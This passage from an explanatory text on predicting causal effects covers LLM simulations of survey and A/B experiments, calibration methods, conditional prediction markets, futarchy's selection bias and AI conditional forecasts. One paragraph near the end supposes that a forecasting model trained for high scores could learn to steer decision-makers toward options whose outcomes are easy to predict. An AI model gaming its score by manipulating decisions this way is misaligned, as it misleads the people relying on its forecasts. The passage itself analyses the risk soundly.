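| Aimed at new customers | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| E-commerce | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Retail | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Travel | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Run in 2020, predicted from 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The figures for small advertisers come from only 55 examples. The loss between years is surprising because all the trials took place within four months. The earlier trials included the holiday shopping season, which may explain some of the loss.

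In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in cells. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual changes in gene activity for three versions of a deep learning model. The correlation averaged 0.34 to 0.44 across all the genes held out of training, but only 0.07 to 0.14 across those whose effects were unlike any in the training data. For those genes, a simple regression on the same inputs did slightly better, at 0.14 to 0.16. The models accurately predicted the effect of lowering one ribosomal gene's activity because the training data included other ribosomal genes with similar effects.

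Users need to know whether a prediction is reliable before they run the experiment. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the distance from the predicted response to the nearest response in the training data. This distance had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.81 in absolute value, almost as strong as the 0.88 for the distance measured from the actual response. But it can be small even when the prediction is wrong, because the model may predict a familiar effect for a gene whose actual effect is unusual.

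Gordon and colleagues recommend running new advertising trials where existing ones are sparse, such as for a new ad format, and regularly adding recent campaigns. A platform could do this continuously by withholding ads from small random groups. Each trial costs some sales, but it also measures its own campaign's effect directly, even if the model would have predicted that effect incorrectly.

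## Can language models predict the result of an experiment before it is run?

Few organizations have run hundreds of trials like those used to train the advertising model in the last section. But a language model's training text already covers many experiments and how people behave in general, so researchers can describe a new experiment to the model and ask how people would respond.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. Such an experiment might randomly assign people to read one of several messages and then ask everyone the same question. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would answer after reading each message, then subtracted one group's average simulated answer from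 another's to get a predicted effect.

Across 476 effects, measured on 105,165 participants, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results, which was at least as good as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. Memorized results therefore can't explain that correlation, though the training data may have included similar experiments. The 2026 *Nature* version also reports high correlations for openly available models, but the predicted effects were systematically too large.

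### How a strong correlation can hide wrong sizes

A correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the actual effects, so tripling every prediction doesn't change it. Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model predicts 3, 6, 9 and 12. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is three times the actual effect. If a message must raise support by at least 5 points to justify its cost, a campaign that relied on the model would send three of the messages, even though none of them raises support that much.

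The correlation also depends on how much the true effects vary across experiments. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is 5/√(25 + 9) = 0.86. Among similar messages whose effects have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, the same errors give a correlation of 0.45. This may help explain why GPT-4's correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once. A charity choosing among ten versions of one appeal is closer to the example with similar messages.

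*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews other tests of this kind. In the largest, Cui and colleagues simulated 156 experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in humans. Statistical significance means little in a simulation, because researchers can easily add simulated respondents until even a tiny difference is significant.

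### Realistic answers and accurate effects

When there is no real experiment to compare with, researchers often check whether the simulated answers look like real people's answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, examined whether this check is informative. They used an experiment that had tested 11 ways of changing people's climate beliefs and behavior on 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small language models simulated each participant's answers, and two standard regression methods predicted the same answers from the same characteristics. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average errors were:

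| | Error in each person's answer | Error in the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting the treatment effects were twice as large. A model can predict answers well and still get the effects wrong, as the earlier model that ignored the treatment did, because most of the variation in people's answers has nothing to do with the experiment.

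Choosing a prompt by how realistic the simulated answers look can make the predicted effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models real answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more accurate overall, but the errors in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, in one case from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that had the models reason from a person's values and beliefs reduced these errors in eight of the nine combinations, but choosing by realism would not have reliably selected it.

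The errors were largest for behavior. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants. A model that overestimates this link may wrongly predict that a message that changes beliefs will also change behavior. Newer and larger models might make smaller errors, but a realism check would still not reveal how large the errors are.

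Simulated respondents also tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). That finding comes from survey questions without an experiment. If simulations also exaggerated group differences in the effects of messages, a campaign could waste effort tailoring messages to groups that respond almost identically.

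### Fine-tuning on past experiments

A developer can also train the language model further on the results of real experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose called SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million responses by 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Each training example is one person's response, rather than one trial's average effect as in the advertising model, so 210 experiments provide far more than 210 examples.

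The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and tested it on studies absent from its training data. The distributions of its simulated responses were 36% closer to the human ones than the original model's, and 15% closer than those of the much larger GPT-4o. When the training data included some of a study's conditions and the model had to predict the others, the improvement was 71%. This second task is easier because the training data already shows how people answer that study's questions. It resembles a practical use in which a researcher tests five messages on people and has the model predict responses to twenty more.

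Random assignment makes these data suitable for learning effects. But the reported gains are in matching distributions of responses, and Li and Ji's results show that such gains need not improve predictions of effects. For example, a model could improve by learning that most people answer 4 on a five-point scale, without learning which message moves them to 5.

### Simulated A/B tests

Survey experiments suit language models because both the action and the response are usually text. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) instead used a general-purpose language model to predict customers' behavior in 67 past tests of marketing banners at Amazon. For each test, they gave the model profiles of 1,000 customers who had taken part. The model predicted whether each customer would click on the old banner and whether they would click on the new one.

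The study compared directions using "sign overlap", which it defined as the average of 1 − |p − q|. Here p is the probability that the new banner was better, calculated from the real test, and q is the same probability calculated from the simulation. The simulations scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

This score is weak evidence of predictive skill, because a predictor can do well by always answering close to 50%. Suppose a third of the tests gave a probability of 95%, a third gave 5%, and a third gave 50%. Someone who knew nothing about the banners could answer 50% every time and score 0.55, 0.55 and 1, which also averages 0.70. The simulated and measured effects had the same sign in 70% of the tests, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, which is better evidence of some real signal. However, another version of *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* concludes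 that this agreement on direction was within the range of uninformed baselines.

The simulations were not useful for deciding which banners to launch. Hut and Masoero classified each result as launch, harmful or inconclusive, and the simulated result matched the real one in 41% of tests, compared with 33% by chance. The predicted effects were usually much too large, so the simulated results looked conclusive even for banners that made no clear difference.

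To correct the sizes, Hut and Masoero simulated customers' behavior before each test, when everyone saw the old banner. The simulated customers were much too active. The researchers compared their clicks with real customers' clicks to get a correction curve, then applied it to the simulated test. In the 16 tests where they tried this, the correction reduced the squared error by a factor of 77 after subtracting the noise in the real results, which means the typical error fell to about a ninth.

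A model could improve this much without learning anything about the banners. If a banner raises clicks by 1% and the simulation predicts 10%, the squared error is 81. Predicting zero would reduce it to 1, an 81-fold improvement. The correction came from a period with no new banner, so it could teach the model how often people click, but not how they respond to a change. A fairer test would compare the corrected predictions with a prediction of no effect for every banner.

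A simulation can also show both banners to the same simulated customer, which provides both potential outcomes. This reduced the standard errors by a factor of 2.4. Showing both banners measures the model's prediction more precisely, but it doesn't bring that prediction closer to what real customers do.

### Published field experiments and messages to patients

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of actions, including job training, housing vouchers and incentives for students. They collected 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, a GPT model read a description of the experiment and chose among the true conclusion, its opposite, and a statement that there was no relationship. The model chose correctly 78% of the time.

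Random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. But if few of the published conclusions report that an action had no effect, a model could guess between the other two options and be right about half the time. The test also left out the sizes of effects, so "job training increases income" could be a correct answer whether or not the increase justified the cost.

The model answered each question several times. It was almost always right on 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong on 18%. Taking its most common answer would therefore correct few of its mistakes, and a consistent answer is not reliably correct. The model had particular trouble with experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

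Choosing the best of several similar actions is harder than choosing between an effect and its opposite. *Beyond One-shot* (Luo, Agarwal and Gao, 2026) reports two field experiments on messages to patients about prescriptions, covering 693,139 patient visits. For the first, behavioral experts wrote 13 messages with a chatbot. An AI agent then analyzed the results, extracted principles from them and wrote 17 new messages for the second. Patients clicked on the best new message 69.8% of the time, 6.5 percentage points more than on the baseline.

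Picking the best of 17 messages after seeing the results exaggerates that message's advantage, but probably not by much here. If the second experiment's 248,448 visits were divided evenly among the new messages and the baseline, each click rate would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and the exaggeration would average less than one percentage point.

Leading language models without access to the experimental data failed to predict which messages would succeed, so the agent's advantage seems to have come from the first experiment's results rather than from general reasoning. Some general theories of behavior did not hold in this setting, which may be why models trained on text about them did poorly.

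### When can a simulated response replace a real one?

Simulated answers don't need to match human answers exactly to reveal an effect. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat the simulated response as a surrogate, like the early clicks that companies use to predict later behavior. Let S be the simulated response, Y the human response and X the measured features. Past experiments with people provide a calibration function:

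μ(x, s) = E[Y | X=x, S=s]

One then simulates the new experiment, converts every simulated response with μ, and compares the averages:

effect = average of μ(X, S) with the action − average of μ(X, S) without it

Suppose that in past tests, headlines with a predicted click rate of 1.0% got 1.2%, and those with a predicted rate of 1.1% got 1.5%. If the model predicts 1.0% and 1.1% for two new headlines, the raw predicted effect is 0.1 percentage points and the calibrated one is 0.3.

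Besides random assignment, this calculation needs two conditions like those described earlier for surrogates. *Surrogacy* means that S and X capture the action's whole effect on Y. It fails if, for example, readers dislike headlines phrased as questions for a reason the language model doesn't account for. A question with a predicted rate of 1.1% might then have an actual rate of only 1.3%, and the true effect would be 0.1 points instead of 0.3. *Comparability* means that the relationship between S and Y in past tests still holds. It fails if readers have since grown tired of a style that used to attract them.

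A third problem is that a language model's answers to the same question vary at random. This weakens the measured relationship between S and Y, and so shrinks the calibrated effect. With a linear calibration, the share of the effect that remains is

signal / (signal + noise/K)

where "signal" is the variance of the model's average answers across cases with the same features, "noise" is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers averaged. If the noise is twice the signal, a single answer recovers a third of the effect, while an average of ten recovers 83%.

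Persson and colleagues tested the method on headlines from Upworthy, the news site whose experiments also appeared in the discussion of reward models. They found 417 tests that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times. When the researchers gave the model the first four words of some headlines, it could not reproduce the rest, which suggests that it had not memorized the data.

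| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncalibrated | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibration with gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibration with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

Persson and colleagues conclude that the last two methods close the gap, because the remaining difference is within sampling error. But that error is so large that the data are also consistent with the random forest missing more than half the effect.

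The uncalibrated predictions were too small here but too large in the survey archive and at Amazon. No fixed correction, such as halving every predicted effect, would have worked in all three settings.

Researchers can test surrogacy on past experiments by checking whether the calibrated predictions have the right average in each group of held-out data. The linear calibration failed this check by 3.8 standard errors, and the other two passed. But passing is weak evidence that surrogacy will hold for a new kind of action. In one of the paper's simulations, a calibration learned from two earlier treatments underestimated the effect of a third by 0.14, when the true effect was 0.72, because part of that effect did not go through the simulated response.

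The method is therefore least reliable for the actions people know least about. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary for engineers, calls the Upworthy data a near-ideal case because the headlines are similar pieces of text and the outcome is a click. The effects of a new pricing model or page layout would be harder to predict. The calibration may also stop working when the provider updates the language model, and fixing it would require new experiments on people.

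### Predictions inside a real trial

Spotify recommends using simulated responses more modestly, to discard weak ideas before testing or to make a real trial more precise.

Discarding ideas is fairly safe when the company can test only a few anyway, because real users will judge the ones that remain. But it creates the selective labels problem that arose with bail decisions, since nobody learns how the rejected ideas would have performed. Hut and Masoero warn that this could systematically exclude changes that help the customers the model simulates worst.

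Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, study the second use. Before looking at any results, a language model predicts each participant's outcome. The analyst then adjusts for chance differences between the groups:

adjusted effect = difference in outcomes − β × difference in average predictions

A regression on the trial's data estimates β, which measures how closely the outcomes follow the predictions. Suppose the treated group's recovery rate is 8 percentage points higher than the control group's, but its members were by chance slightly healthier to begin with, so their average predicted recovery rate was 2 points higher. If β is 0.5, the adjusted effect is 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 7 points.

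Random assignment makes the expected difference in predictions between the groups zero, so this adjustment adds only a tiny bias, which vanishes as the trial grows. If the predictions are useless, β will be close to zero and the estimate will hardly change. In large trials, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes within each group. A trial can then reach the same precision with that fraction of the participants.

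Some methods set β to 1 in advance, which removes this protection. The estimate is still unbiased, but its variance can increase if the correlation is below about 0.5.

Arbour and colleagues tried several methods on two survey experiments with 600 participants each, which compared asking people to opt in with asking them to opt out. GPT-5.4 made the predictions from long profiles based on each participant's answers to 500 earlier questions. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses:

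| Method | Organ donation | Green energy |
|---|---|---|
| Trial data alone | 4.4 (4.0) | 24.7 (4.0) |
| Predictions replace each person's missing outcome | −27.8 (2.9) | −19.6 (3.7) |
| Predictions used for adjustment | 4.4 (4.0) | 24.7 (3.7) |

Using the predictions in place of the missing potential outcomes reversed the sign of both effects, and the smaller standard errors made the wrong estimates look more precise. Using the same predictions for adjustment left both estimates unchanged and reduced the variance by 2.7% for organ donation and 14.3% for green energy. The green energy trial could therefore have reached its original precision with about 514 participants instead of 600.

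Language model predictions help less when a company already has good data on its users. In a test of a search engine's ranking on 5,000 users of an online platform, a language model's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%. Adjusting for each user's number of earlier conversions reduced it by 15.5%, and using both reduced it by 16.4%. In an email experiment, a simple regression on eight facts about each customer reduced the variance by 2.9%, compared with 1.1% for the language model.

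Predictions are more likely to help when the useful information is in text that a regression can't easily use, such as interviews or open-ended survey answers. Even then, researchers have to weigh the cost of generating predictions against the cost of recruiting more people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps divide a budget between the two.

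## Do forecasts of "what happens if we decide X" measure the effect of deciding X?

Some decisions can't be tested in advance because they happen only once, such as a company dismissing its chief executive or a government signing a particular treaty. People who face them often rely on conditional forecasts, which estimate an outcome given that someone makes a certain decision.

Prediction markets are one source of these forecasts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. In a conditional market, the operator cancels all bets unless a certain decision is taken. A company could open one market on its future share price if the board dismisses the chief executive, and another on the price if the board keeps her. Once the board decides, one market goes ahead and traders in the other get their money back.

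In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to advise decisions, as he recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025). He calls the idea futarchy when governments use it. Voters would choose how to measure national welfare, traders would bet on its level under each policy, and the government would adopt the policy with the highest estimated welfare.

A bet in a conditional market counts only if the decision is made. Traders therefore profit by estimating E[Y | A=a], the expected outcome given that the decision was made, while the board or government making the decision needs E[Y | do(A=a)], the expected outcome if it intervenes to set A=a.

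### What a decision reveals

Hanson calls the gap between the two decision selection bias. It was already on the list of potential problems in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, and he gives an example about a chief executive in *Decision Selection Bias*. Here is a simplified version. The company is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble, and the board knows which, but the traders don't:

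| | Share price if she stays | Share price if she goes | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | $130 | $120 | Keep |
| In trouble | $70 | $100 | Dismiss |
| Average | $100 | $110 | |
| Price in the conditional market | $130 | $100 | |

Traders know that the board will keep her only if the company is healthy, so they expect $130 if she stays and $100 if she goes. Someone who read these prices as effects of the decision would keep her. But for anyone who doesn't know whether the company is healthy, dismissing her is the better choice, with an expected price of $110 rather than $100.

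The bias can arise even when nobody has secret information. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) describes a hypothetical US election in which the winner has no effect on whether a foreign dictator launches a nuclear attack. Everyone agrees that the world is in one of seven equally likely states. The first candidate wins in three of them, one of which includes an attack, and the second wins in four, one of which includes an attack. The markets therefore give a 33% chance of an attack if the first candidate wins and 25% if the second does. If someone installed either candidate regardless of the vote, the chance would be two in seven, or 29%. The market estimates differ because a rebellion may overthrow the dictator before the election, which would prevent an attack and help the second candidate.

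One could correct this by running separate markets for the case where the dictator falls and the case where he survives, then averaging the prices, as with severity in the hospital records. But each additional yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets, and traders would have to agree on the confounders.

Timing helps with a different problem, reverse causation. If falling share prices cause boards to dismiss chief executives, traders can be asked to forecast the share price in two years given a dismissal next month. The later price can't have caused the dismissal, but something else could still cause both. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the blogger Dynomight gives the example of a new owner who is rumored to hate the chief executive and to want to ruin the company. The chief executive's dismissal would suggest that the rumor is true, so traders would expect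 a low share price after it even if she were terrible at her job.

Hanson thinks reversals like the one in his example are rare, because he chose the example as a worst case. He argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't reflect. He therefore advises letting insiders trade or basing the decision on the prices alone.

### Two coins

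In 2025, Dynomight argued that basing the decision on market prices doesn't solve the problem, and gave an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Each coin has a market whose contracts pay $1 if the coin lands heads. When trading ends, the operator flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and cancels the other market.

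Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. But suppose traders will learn before trading ends whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the operator will flip it, and each contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and everyone will get a refund. Someone who buys a contract on B for 90 cents can gain 10 cents and can't lose anything, so the price should approach $1.

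The news doesn't have to be certain. Let q be the chance that it comes out in time. Bets on B are void only if the news comes out and is bad, which has a probability of 0.41q. As long as B otherwise has the higher price, its contracts are worth

price of B = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q)

A 5% chance of news is enough to raise coin B's price to just over 60 cents, above coin A's. If q is 50%, B's price is 74 cents. In both cases, the operator will flip B when no news arrives, even though A is more likely to land heads. This mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss can be larger. With q still at 50%, a trick coin with only a 45% chance of always landing heads would sell for 62 cents, which is also more than coin A's price.

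The price of a bet on an option can be distorted when the market might cancel the bet and refund the traders. If the option is certain to go ahead, nobody expects a refund, so the price doesn't have this distortion.

Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't fix this as long as the operator returns everyone's money when the final price is too low. Suppose two traders each expect a policy to go ahead half the time, and to succeed in 80% of those cases. In the other half, one thinks the policy would have succeeded 60% of the time, and the other thinks 20%. Their estimates of the policy's chance of success if imposed are then 70% and 50%. But bets pay out only in the cases on which they agree, so any given bet is worth the same to both traders, and no such payout rule can make each of them bid what they believe about the policy.

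### Deciding before more news arrives

Hanson agrees that the prices in the coin example are badly biased and that nobody should base decisions on them. He replies that the bias arises only when traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides. Organizations can avoid that order by announcing the time of the decision just before it is made and letting people with inside information trade.

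If an organization doesn't know when it will want to decide, Hanson suggests holding a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as an option. In the coin example, the options would be to flip A now, flip B now, or wait. Bets on B would count only if the operator flipped it immediately, before any news, so they would be worth 59 cents. If the nature of B were due to become known the next day, waiting would be worth 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 cents, and should have the highest price in the market.

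This works in theory, but the other traders' bids are also information. Someone who thinks a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads might reasonably pay more than 40 cents if the flip happens only when the final price exceeds 50 cents, because the price will probably go that high only if other people have good reason to think heads is more likely than that. Only a bid at the final price, just before the decision, is free of this effect. Hanson recommends measuring prices over a short, known period and paying more for information just before it. This should leave little bias if the important information comes out by then. Governments and companies often can't arrange that, because they keep learning things until they act.

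### The coins on Manifold

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran the coin example as a real market in 2025. Under the rules, the nature of coin B would be revealed 24 hours before trading ended. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly pushed the price of coin B to about 90%. Another user opened more markets to correct the price, but the gap remained.

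Dynomight took this as confirmation, since everyone knew that coin A had the better chance and still paid much more for B. Defenders of futarchy pointed out that the prices were right by the time the market closed, after the news. Dynomight answered with a version in which a random number each day can either end the market or reveal the coin. Both are equally likely, so q is 50% and the price should stay near 74 cents until one happens. Hanson's calculation for this version also gives a price well above 59 cents.

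The newsletter agrees that the market was flawed but compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which good design can limit. It lists three artificial features of the example: traders knew the exact odds, they knew that one option's nature would be revealed before the decision, and the market's own prices determined the result in a predictable way. The second feature is less artificial than it seems, because when two options are close, even a small chance of news before the decision is enough to cause the flaw. The third is part of futarchy itself, which proposes using market prices to make decisions.

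The newsletter also describes a match in which Manifold's traders used conditional markets to choose their moves in rock-paper-scissors and won four rounds to three. A player choosing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is weak evidence that the method works.

### Paying for forecasts about the road not taken

The impossibility result applies when rejected options are never tried. If every option has some chance of being chosen, a payment rule can reward honest forecasts about all of them. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved this using scoring rules in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011).

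A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. One common rule pays 1 − (y − r)², where r is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn 0.79 by saying so and 0.75 by saying 90%. In a market version, each forecaster earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects to earn (r₀ − p)² − (r − p)² by changing the forecast from r₀ to r.

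This stops working when the forecasts determine what gets tested. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the better forecast:

| | Current forecast | Expert's belief | Honest forecast | Dishonest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A succeeds | 70% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Product B succeeds | 10% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the expert is honest, the company launches A, and she expects to earn (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01. If she understates A's chances, the company launches B, and she expects to earn (0.1 − 0.6)² = 0.25 for her large correction to B's forecast. Because the company never launches A in that case, nobody finds out that she lied about it.

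Now suppose that the company launches the product with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, and divides each score by the probability of the choice that produced it. Scores for the less favored product therefore count 20 times as much. The expert's expected earnings are

- honest: 0.95 × 0.01/0.95 + 0.05 × 0.25/0.05 = 0.26
- dishonest: 0.95 × 0.25/0.95 + 0.05 × (−0.08)/0.05 = 0.17

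The −0.08 is the expected score for changing A's forecast from 70% to 50% when the truth is 80%. The probabilities cancel, so the expert earns on average what she would have earned if the company had tested both products. This is the same inverse-probability weighting that corrects the logs of deployed systems. Forecasters don't need to know the probabilities, as long as none is zero. The theorem assumes that forecasters care only about their average earnings and ignore how their forecasts influence later forecasters.

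*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to do the same with ordinary trading. A contract on an option with a 5% chance of being chosen pays $20 if the option is chosen and succeeds, and nothing otherwise, with no refunds. If the option would succeed 60% of the time, the contract is worth 0.05 × 0.60 × $20 = 60 cents, matching the 60% probability the decision-maker wants to estimate.

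Researchers have used this design to choose which published experiments to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether the results of 41 studies would hold up. The traders knew the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random from the other 17. Each of those 17 had a 2-in-17 chance of being repeated, so bets on them paid 8.5 times as much. The results held up for 83% of the top 12 and 33% of the bottom 12. The prices were therefore informative, but this was an easier problem than predicting a policy's effect, because repeating a study doesn't change whether its finding is true.

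*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon et al., 2020) describes a similar scheme for a US defense research program that had thousands of claims to assess but money to check only a few hundred. A simple version would give every claim a 5% chance of being checked and multiply the payoffs by 20.

### What the random draw costs

The decision-maker must sometimes take an option that the forecasts say is worse. If the worse option loses $1 million, taking it 5% of the time costs $50,000 per decision on average. A smaller probability reduces this cost but makes the payoffs more extreme. At 5%, a trader who thinks a 60-cent contract is worth 65 cents loses the whole 60 cents about 97% of the time. At 0.1%, a winning contract would have to pay $1,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) warns that small probabilities also expose the decision-maker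 to large worst-case losses.

Dynomight describes a gentler design in which the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On a 20, the bets count and a coin flip makes the decision. On any other number, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker can choose freely, including by looking at the prices. Because bets count only when the decision is random, the prices estimate effects. But traders have little reason to take part, because a bet on one option counts only if the die shows 20 and the coin picks that option, which happens one time in 40. An expected profit of 5 cents on a 60-cent contract shrinks to an eighth of a cent, while a savings account paying 4% would earn 2.4 cents on the same money in a year. Manipulation also becomes cheaper. A contractor that wants to be hired can bid up its own price and lose money on those bids only one time in 40, while the decision-maker is free to rely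 on that price 19 times in 20.

Traders must also believe that the board would follow the draw, even if that meant dismissing a good chief executive because of a die roll. If they expect the board to ignore the draw whenever the stakes are high, they will price the contracts for the cases in which the board follows it, and the selection bias returns. A public lottery can prove that the draw was fair, but it can't force anyone to act on the result. Some decisions also shouldn't be randomized. Dynomight discusses a market on whether a NATO no-fly zone over Ukraine would lead to nuclear war, and hopes that NATO doesn't randomize that choice.

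Hanson suggests randomizing in only one direction, by rejecting a random 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have passed. Failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. Comparing the proposals that passed with those rejected by chance would then be a small randomized trial, but only of proposals good enough to pass. The market would have to separate random rejections from ordinary ones, because proposals that fail on their merits differ from those that would have passed.

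Decisions about which experiments to run are easier to randomize. Dynomight proposes opening markets on the results of 100 possible randomized trials, funding five of the trials at random to settle the bets on them, and using the market prices for the rest to choose ten more to fund.

### Doing without the draw

A market can also rely on a natural experiment. Hanson has proposed election markets in which bets count only if the vote is nearly tied, so that the winner is almost random. This is the logic of regression discontinuity, so the estimate applies only to close elections. If a narrow result itself causes unrest, the market's estimate will include the effect of that unrest.

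Wang and Pfeiffer avoid randomization by changing what the experts forecast. Suppose a company has a private survey about a new product. In their simulations, such a signal is favorable two thirds of the time if the product will succeed and one third of the time if it won't. The company asks experts to forecast the survey result instead of the product's success, and pays them when it reveals the survey. An expert who gives the product an 80% chance of success should forecast a favorable survey with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60%, and the company can work backward from 60% to 80%. Because it can pay for forecasts about products it never launches, it can always choose the best one.

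The survey is a surrogate for the product's success, and it works only if we know how the two are related. If the survey overstates demand for expensive products, honest experts will predict the overstated result. The experts' information must also be related to the survey only through the product's true prospects.

A decision-maker with a single adviser can take the simpler option of paying the adviser a share of the profits and following the advice. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, compares asking experts for recommendations with asking for predictions. A share of the profits gives one adviser a reason to recommend the best action, but it doesn't provide a way to combine the advice of several advisers who disagree.

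### Conditional questions for AI forecasters

Language models can now answer any number of conditional questions, but their answers have the same ambiguity as market prices. *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. The model gave 62% if the US passed a law by the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems, and 8% if it didn't. It put the chance of such a law at only 1.5% and reasoned that Congress would pass one only after a major shock, which would make a disaster more likely. It did not predict that the pause itself would cause a disaster. FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned conditional forecast that would badly mislead a policymaker.

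Training a model on resolved conditional questions would reinforce this kind of answer. Suppose the questions ask whether each bank will fail within a year if a regulator gives it an emergency loan, and whether it will fail if the regulator doesn't. The regulator lends to 100 troubled banks, and 30 of them fail. Of the 900 other banks, 45 fail. Without the loans, 60 of the troubled banks would have failed, so lending halved their risk. But only one of the two questions about each bank can be resolved, and a model trained on the resolved ones will learn a 30% chance of failure with a loan and 5% without. It will score well on new questions of the same kind. If the questions include each bank's accounts, the model can compare similar banks. This is a form of adjustment, and it fails if the regulator knew something that the accounts don't show.

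If a model's forecasts influence decisions, training it for high scores could also reinforce forecasts that steer decision-makers toward options whose outcomes are easy to predict, because only the chosen options produce a score. The same problem arises with the paid expert in the product example. Dividing each score by the probability of the choice would remove this tendency too, but only if decisions are sometimes made at random. The next section covers forecasts that change the outcome itself.

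Questions about randomized trials don't have these problems. The answer to a question such as "how much lower will the failure rate be in the group offered loans?" compares groups that were assigned by chance. The tests of GPT-4 on survey experiments used answers of this kind, and markets can use them too. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* opened markets on self-run randomized trials, then carried out two of the trials, one on vitamin D and one on a technique for dividing work into timed sessions. Two results are far too few to judge the forecasts, a limitation noted in the post.

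FutureSearch instead tries to get causal answers through the wording of the question. It prompts the model to imagine advising the decision-maker in person, shortly before the decision, and to forecast each alternative as a separate hypothetical. The model should include other people's reactions, such as donors who give more after seeing someone else give. FutureSearch limits the method to cases with a specific decision-maker who supplies the relevant context, decides soon, and can't easily reverse the decision. Grants usually fit this description, but FutureSearch acknowledges that it did not fix the AI pause example.

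The prompt resembles Hanson's remedy, since it leaves little time for news between the forecast and the decision. FutureSearch bases its confidence in the method on the model's written reasoning and on its forecaster's record with ordinary questions, neither of which measures errors in predicted effects. A grantmaker could measure these errors directly by funding a random half of 200 borderline applications and comparing the difference in success rates between funded and unfunded projects with the predicted difference. If about half the projects succeed, the measured difference would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, small enough to detect a forecaster that greatly exaggerates what grants achieve.

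## What if the prediction itself changes the outcome?

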